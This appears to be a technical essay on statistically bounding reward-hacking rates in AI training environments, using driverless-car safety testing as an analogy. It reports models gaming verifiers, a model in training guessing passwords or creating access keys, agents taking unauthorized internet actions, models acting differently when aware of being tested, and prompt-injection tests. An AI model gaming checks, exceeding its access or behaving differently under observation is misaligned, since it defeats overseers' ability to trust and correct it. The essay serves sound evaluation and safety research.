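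Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the distance RAND required, but not without a death. With two deaths, it would take about 578 million miles to show that the death rate is no higher than RAND's benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Leaving out both crashes would make the comparison unfair, even though neither appears to have been Waymo's fault, because the human figures include drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light.

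### Where the comparison with training holds

Both problems involve rare events, and the arithmetic is identical.

In both driving and reward-hack testing, people may be tempted to use frequent minor events as a proxy for rare grave ones. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would imply an 82% reduction in deaths if the same share of injury crashes were fatal for its cars as for human drivers. But the mix of crashes can change a great deal. About 6% of injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark led to a serious injury or a death, compared with under 2% for Waymo's own cars. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The change in severity was favourable in this case, but a different system could have fewer minor crashes and more deadly ones.

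Another proxy for safety in driving is the rate of disengagements, when a human test driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues say it is wrong and potentially dangerous to treat a falling rate as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, and so fail to take over when they should. A company that wants good figures also has a reason to reduce disengagements instead of crashes.

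A developer who counts blocked attempts to cheat has a similar problem. If the count falls during training, the model may have stopped trying to cheat, or it may have found an unblocked way past the verifier. A low rate of trivial hacks, such as returning a constant answer, bounds the rate of tampering with the grader only if the ratio between the two is known and stays fixed. Training can change that ratio because it reinforces whichever kind of hack earns reward.

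Software changes also cause problems in both fields. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them. Waymo combines miles from many releases because each release alone has too few. This is reasonable for measuring how many crashes its service has avoided so far, but it does not show that the next release is safe, and Waymo evaluates each new release separately before using it.

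Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a clean record for one version is worth to the next. Suppose engineers start with 90% confidence in their safety goal and version A then drives 69 million miles without a death, just enough to claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The number of clean miles that version B needs for the same claim depends on how sure they are that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed for B |
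|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |
| 10% or less | no number is enough |

At 80%, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even with A's record to draw on. The original 90% confidence was in A, and the engineers are less confident about B. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A increase the number that B needs, because a very long clean record makes it more likely that A was exceptionally safe and that B is worse.

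In this calculation, no amount of testing helps if the developer's confidence that B is no worse is at or below 100% minus their starting confidence in the goal. A developer who starts at 50% therefore needs to be more than 50% sure that B is no worse. A policy partway through training is a new version, and in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, training made hacks and attempted hacks roughly a thousand times as common. Few developers could honestly be more than 50% sure that their trained policy will hack no more than the one they audited. Under this method, a developer who is not that sure cannot apply the audit's results to the trained policy and would need separate evidence about its hack rate.

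The same table applies when a car moves to a new city, which is like adding new environments to a training pool. The gap between San Francisco and Phoenix in the IIHS study shows that performance in one city can be a poor guide to another.

### Where it breaks down

RAND's main obstacle, the time it takes to collect enough trials, is much smaller for an auditor because episodes are much faster to run than miles are to drive. Xiaomi's batches of about 25,000 episodes are more than eight times the number of clean episodes needed to show a hack rate below 0.1%. Even a bound of one in a million would take three million clean episodes, or about 120 such batches, which would be expensive but would not take centuries.

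Training runs can include many episodes because each one takes little compute. At a rate of one hack in 100,000 episodes, a run of a million episodes would contain ten hacks on average. The auditor can run more trials than a car company, but has to rule out lower rates per trial to get the same assurance about the run as a whole.

Auditors can also replay a policy's hack. They can restore the workspace, run the same commands and see whether the verifier accepts the result again. They can then test a repair against the same hack and keep the unrepaired version as a positive control for the next audit. Engineers can't repeat a fatal crash with the same people and vehicles, so they have to reconstruct it in simulation, and their findings are only as reliable as the simulator. An auditor who restores the environment used in training has the real verifier, so one confirmed hack can lead to a tested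 repair far more easily than one crash can.

The most important difference, which weakens the developer's case, is that an undetected hack in training earns reward and makes similar hacks more likely. Other drivers and pedestrians sometimes create situations that a driverless car handles badly, but they are not rewarded for doing so, and a crash does not make the next one more likely. If anything, it makes another less likely, because engineers study it and correct the software. A constant failure rate is therefore a reasonable first approximation for a finished car in a familiar city, but a poor one for a policy that is learning from its own hacks.

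A thousandfold rise on American roads, like the one Wong and colleagues saw in training, would take the death rate from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to about one every 90,000 miles. Road testing would soon reveal such a change, but an audit that ends before training starts cannot detect a rise that happens during training.

### Accelerated testing and targeted attack

Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing among the methods that could supplement ordinary driving. Testers put a product under more stress than it would meet in normal use so that failures come sooner, then work out what the results imply for normal use. A car maker can do this by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them.

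Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. Engineers stage 3,000 such events, independently and realistically, and the driverless car never crashes. The rule of three bounds the chance of a crash at 0.1% per event. Multiplying by the frequency of the events gives an upper bound of one such crash per 10 million miles. Ordinary driving would take 30 million miles to give the same bound, because the car would have to drive that far to meet 3,000 dangerous cut-ins.

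The bound covers only the situations that the engineers staged. Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, since none of those were in the sample. Similarly, an audit that tests a policy only on known exploits provides less evidence about unknown ones.

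A targeted attack is the auditor's version of accelerated testing. Telling a model to hack, or letting it read the verifier's code, can reveal exploits in a few attempts that might not appear in thousands of ordinary episodes. Using those results to estimate the exploit rate in normal use is much harder than the equivalent step for cars. A car maker can estimate how often dangerous cut-ins happen by watching traffic, but a developer would need to know how often the *trained* policy will try each exploit, and training has not yet determined that frequency.

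The developer can avoid this unknown by assuming the worst case, in which the trained policy uses, in every episode, every exploit it can learn. The earlier bound of 1.9%, from a failed verifier-aware attack on 200 environments, relies on this assumption.

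## Stating the claim and deciding whether to train

The sentence "No reward hacking was observed" leaves out the size of the audit, the attacker and the detector. The developer who found no hacks in 200 environments could write this instead:

> We drew 200 environments at random from the training pool. We told a model to hack them, without letting it read the verifiers' code, and it made ten fresh attempts at each. Reviewers dismissed five flagged episodes, leaving confirmed hacks in 0 of 200 environments. In a separate test, our detector and reviewers caught 80 of 100 known hacks. With 95% confidence (one-sided), this attacker can hack at most 1.9% of the pool within ten attempts. We have not changed the environments since the audit. The bound does not cover stronger attackers or kinds of hack missing from the detector test.

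With these details, readers who doubt an assumption can change it and recalculate the bound.

### What to report

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* offers a template with 22 fields for reporting a test that found nothing. A report on an audit of environments needs about half of them. It can leave out statistical power, which concerns comparisons between two models, and consistency across rewordings of a prompt, because training uses each environment as it stands. It also needs the detector's sensitivity and the changes made since the audit, which the template lacks.

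| Item | Entry for the example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool and sampling | 200 environments, drawn at random from the training pool | The bound covers only the pool that the sample represents |
| Unit | One environment, positive if any of its episodes was a hack | The same audit gives 1.5% per environment and 0.15% per independent episode |
| Count | 0 of 200, with five dismissed flags | A bare "0%" may be a rounded figure, and the dismissals may be wrong |
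| Attempts | Ten per environment, each from a fresh start | The hackable share rises with the number of attempts |
| Attacker and access | Named model, told to hack, no access to the verifier's code | Another attacker may hack far more environments |
| Detector | Model judge and human reviewers, 80 of 100 known hacks caught | The bound rises as sensitivity falls |
| Positive control | None | Without one, nobody knows how often this attacker finds an exploit that exists |
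| Correlation | Not needed for the share; 0.5, borrowed, for the rate per episode | It moves the bound on the rate from 0.15% to 0.51% |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided | Software often prints the higher two-sided limit |
| Evidence required | A hundredfold fall in the odds of a bad pool | It shows whether the audit was large enough for the decision |
| Changes since the audit | None | Clean episodes say little about a verifier that someone has since rewritten |

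A developer who has run a positive control must not count the detector's misses twice. If the control's success rate includes only hacks that the detector flagged and the reviewers confirmed, that rate already reflects the sensitivity of both.

Several of these entries are much more useful if the developer sets them before the audit, because a developer who has seen a clean result could pick the unit that gives the lower bound or the cost estimate that permits training. The same paper recommends preregistering the sampling plan, the rates the test should detect and the decision criteria. Rajan adds that auditors should name the attacker and repeat its runs.

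### The example with its corrections

The 1.9% in the developer's statement includes one correction, for missed hacks. A further correction estimates what a stronger attacker would have found.

| Step | Calculation | Bound on the hackable share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean count | 3/200 | 1.5% | The sample represents the environments that training will use |
| Missed hacks | 3/(200 × 0.8) | 1.9% | The detector catches unknown hacks as often as known ones |
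| Stronger attacker | 1.9% × 2.6 | 4.8% | A ratio measured on other tasks holds for this pool |

*The last figure uses unrounded inputs.*

The second step is cautious if the detector misses hacks at random. When the attacker hacks an environment three times, such a detector has three chances to detect a hack, so it would catch more than 80% of these environments. But if all three hacks use a trick that the detector cannot recognise, it will miss them all.

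The third step uses the ratio of 2.6 between Rajan's two attackers, who could both see the tests and part of the correct fix. The example's attacker had less information and more attempts, so the ratio between it and a stronger model could be quite different. Even for Rajan's own tasks, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 4.5, if we treat the two sets of results as independent samples. That range alone would put the bound anywhere from 2.7% to 8.4%. The 4.8% is a 95% bound multiplied by a guessed ratio, so the developer shouldn't attach "95% confidence" to it.

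Any of the three assumptions could be wrong, but the last is most likely to make the answer meaningless. With the ratio of 40 that Gemini 3.1 Pro showed on the repaired KernelBench tasks, the bound would be 75%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which a search before training was too weak. Anthropic attacks new environments before training on them, but these tests missed some hacks in environments where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. In some tasks, the model faced a login screen and had no password. Training rewarded it for guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Reviewers noticed this fairly early in the training run. Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix and found that about half rewarded hacking or left a way to hack available.

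Anthropic gives two reasons for the miss: it had tested the environments with older, less capable models, and it had not retested older environments after improving its tests. If half of the example's pool were hackable, the stronger attacker would have to hack at least 27 times as many environments as the weaker one for the 1.9% to be correct. A developer who used Rajan's 2.6 would be wrong by a factor of ten.

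### How much evidence the decision needs

Whether to start training depends on both the upper bound and the loss from each possible mistake. Training on an unacceptable pool may ruin the run or produce a model that cheats in use, while delaying training on an acceptable one wastes time and computing power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses these two losses to derive a threshold for releasing a model, and the same steps work for deciding whether to train.

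Let L be the cost of training on a bad pool divided by the cost of a needless delay. Training has the lower expected cost when:

P(bad pool) × L ≤ P(acceptable pool)

Dividing both sides by L and by the probability of an acceptable pool shows that the odds of a bad pool must be at most 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the audit's result. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than a threshold τ (tau):

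τ = 1/(L × O)

If a bad pool would cost 100 times as much as a delay, and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. A clean audit then has to make a bad pool a hundred times less likely relative to an acceptable one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the number of clean trials for this standard, and for the simpler one of keeping the chance of a false all-clear below 5%:

| Standard | Worrying rate of 1% | Worrying rate of 0.01% |
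|---|---|---|
| A clean result has under a 5% chance at the worrying rate | 299 | 29,956 |
| The odds of the worrying rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 92,097 |

The second row assumes the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. In both rows, a trial is one independent episode if the claim is about the rate per episode, and one environment if it is about the share of environments that are hackable. Few pools contain 92,097 environments, so even with an unlimited budget, a developer often could not show by counting that the share is that low.

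Raising the cost ratio L from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of trials by half, while making the worrying rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten. Pessimistic prior odds also add fairly few trials. A developer who starts at nine to one that the pool is bad needs about 48% more trials than one who starts at even odds.

Suppose the developer in the example would accept a pool in which the stronger attacker can hack 2.5% of environments, but not one in which it can hack 5%. The 200 clean environments provide less evidence with each correction:

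| Corrections | Likelihood ratio | Highest L at which to train, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0055 | 180 |
| Missed hacks | 0.016 | 62 |
| Missed hacks and a weaker attacker | 0.21 | 4.8 |

With both corrections, the developer should train only if a bad pool would be less than about five times as harmful as a delay. Without them, the same audit would appear to justify training even if a bad pool were 180 times as harmful as a delay.

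AI companies do sometimes delay training. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies paused some reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. The case for waiting was much stronger after those known incidents than it is after an audit that finds no reward hacks.

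Developers also have options between training on everything and waiting. Anthropic removed the computer-use environments that had failed its audit from future runs until it could improve them. A developer can do the same with any group of environments that the audit covered poorly, and then loses only what the model would have learned from that group during the delay. Close monitoring during training also lowers L, because a hack that reviewers catch early does less damage.

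### More episodes or a stronger attacker

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the developer needs more evidence than 200 environments provided. With the same attacker and Rajan's ratio as the correction, the audit would need 588 environments without a hack. With the stronger attacker, it would need 224. The stronger attacker is therefore cheaper overall if it costs less than 2.6 times as much per environment. The developer would also no longer have to borrow Rajan's ratio.

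Running more episodes is worthwhile when the attacker has already done well on a hard positive control and the sample is small. If the attacker hacked 90% of environments with known exploits that earlier searches had missed, finding no hacks in 200 environments would give an upper bound of 1.7% on the exploit rate, and finding none in 667 would lower it to 0.5%.

When the control rate is low or unknown, the developer should improve the attacker before enlarging the sample, because a larger sample would only measure more precisely how little a weak attacker can find. The developer may be able to do this without waiting for a new model. Anthropic found that weaker models discovered more of the hacks that later models would find when given much more computing power per attempt and specific prompts and tools.

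Some rates are too low for either option to be enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* sets a practical limit of 100,000 trials. A clean result from that many trials cannot halve the odds of a worrying rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. An auditor whose episodes cost little to run may be able to set a higher limit, but will still have one. Under the template, evaluators state when a rate is too low for clean results within the limit to settle the question, and name the other evidence they rely on. For an environment, this could be a review of the verifier's code, or a design that puts the clock and the tests where the model cannot reach them.

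### What developers report

Published results rarely contain enough information to apply any of this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examined nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and May 2025, and found only one rate of harmful behavior reported with an exact numerator and denominator. This is presumably the Claude 2 result of four prompts in 328. Research papers are not much better. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

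Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models reports two zero or near-zero results about cheating in training. It also reports a zero for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

| Item | Rewarded cheating | Misuse of credentials | Prompt injection in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | About 0.06% of episodes | No episode flagged | 0 of 110 scenarios |
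| Denominator | Not stated | Not stated | 110 scenarios, ten attempts each |
| Attacker | The model in training | The model in training | Red teamers' attacks, developed against an older model |
| Detector | Claude Opus 4.8 | Classifier that flags only clear-cut cases | A program in each scenario |
| Sensitivity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bound that readers can calculate | None | None | 2.7% of scenarios |

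*Three results from Anthropic's System Card.*

Anthropic sampled episodes at every step of the run, so the 0.06% figure for rewarded cheating describes the policy as it changed. Unlike an audit before training, it doesn't require guessing a ratio between two policies. The rate is also the lowest of any model in the comparison. Earlier Claude models ranged from 0.12% to 0.44% on the same large family of coding environments. But 0.06% still amounts to 600 rewarded cheats in a million episodes, and it covers only attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Overwriting KernelBench's clock, for example, would not count.

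The zero for credentials is harder to interpret. Earlier models were all below 0.01% on the same fixed set of environments, so a zero is informative only if the sample was large. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent episodes even with a perfect detector. This classifier misses anything that isn't clear-cut, and the card doesn't report how much it misses. The zero also doesn't describe the whole training run. Over the full training mix, which includes newer environments, the classifier flagged the same model in 0.43% of episodes, counting attempts as well as completed misuse.

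The browser result comes closest to a full statement of the claim. The zero applies to the model with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in ten of the 110 scenarios. This clustering implies a correlation of about 0.4 between attempts at the same scenario. If that correlation also holds with the safeguards on, the upper bound per attempt is about 0.8%, compared with 0.27% if attempts are independent. Both bounds apply only to attacks like these, which the red teamers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who worked directly against the new model might do better.

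A search of existing logs can follow the same list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers models that broke into real computer systems during security tests, rather than reward hacking. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

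The four known incidents serve as a small positive control. The search found all four, which shows with 95% confidence only that it catches more than 47% of such incidents. At a 47% catch rate, it would miss all of four further incidents about 8% of the time and all of five about 4% of the time, so a few could remain undiscovered. All four known incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds, and the very large denominator fixes neither this nor the small number of known incidents.

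If the model may have recognised the audit, the report should also address how that could have affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the system card for the successor model Mythos 5.2, notes that in 43% of transcripts from a behavioral audit, a judge concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The card gives little indication of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse. If a model held back from hacking in 43% of the example's environments, independently in each rather than throughout the audit, the bound of 1.9% would rise to 3.3%.
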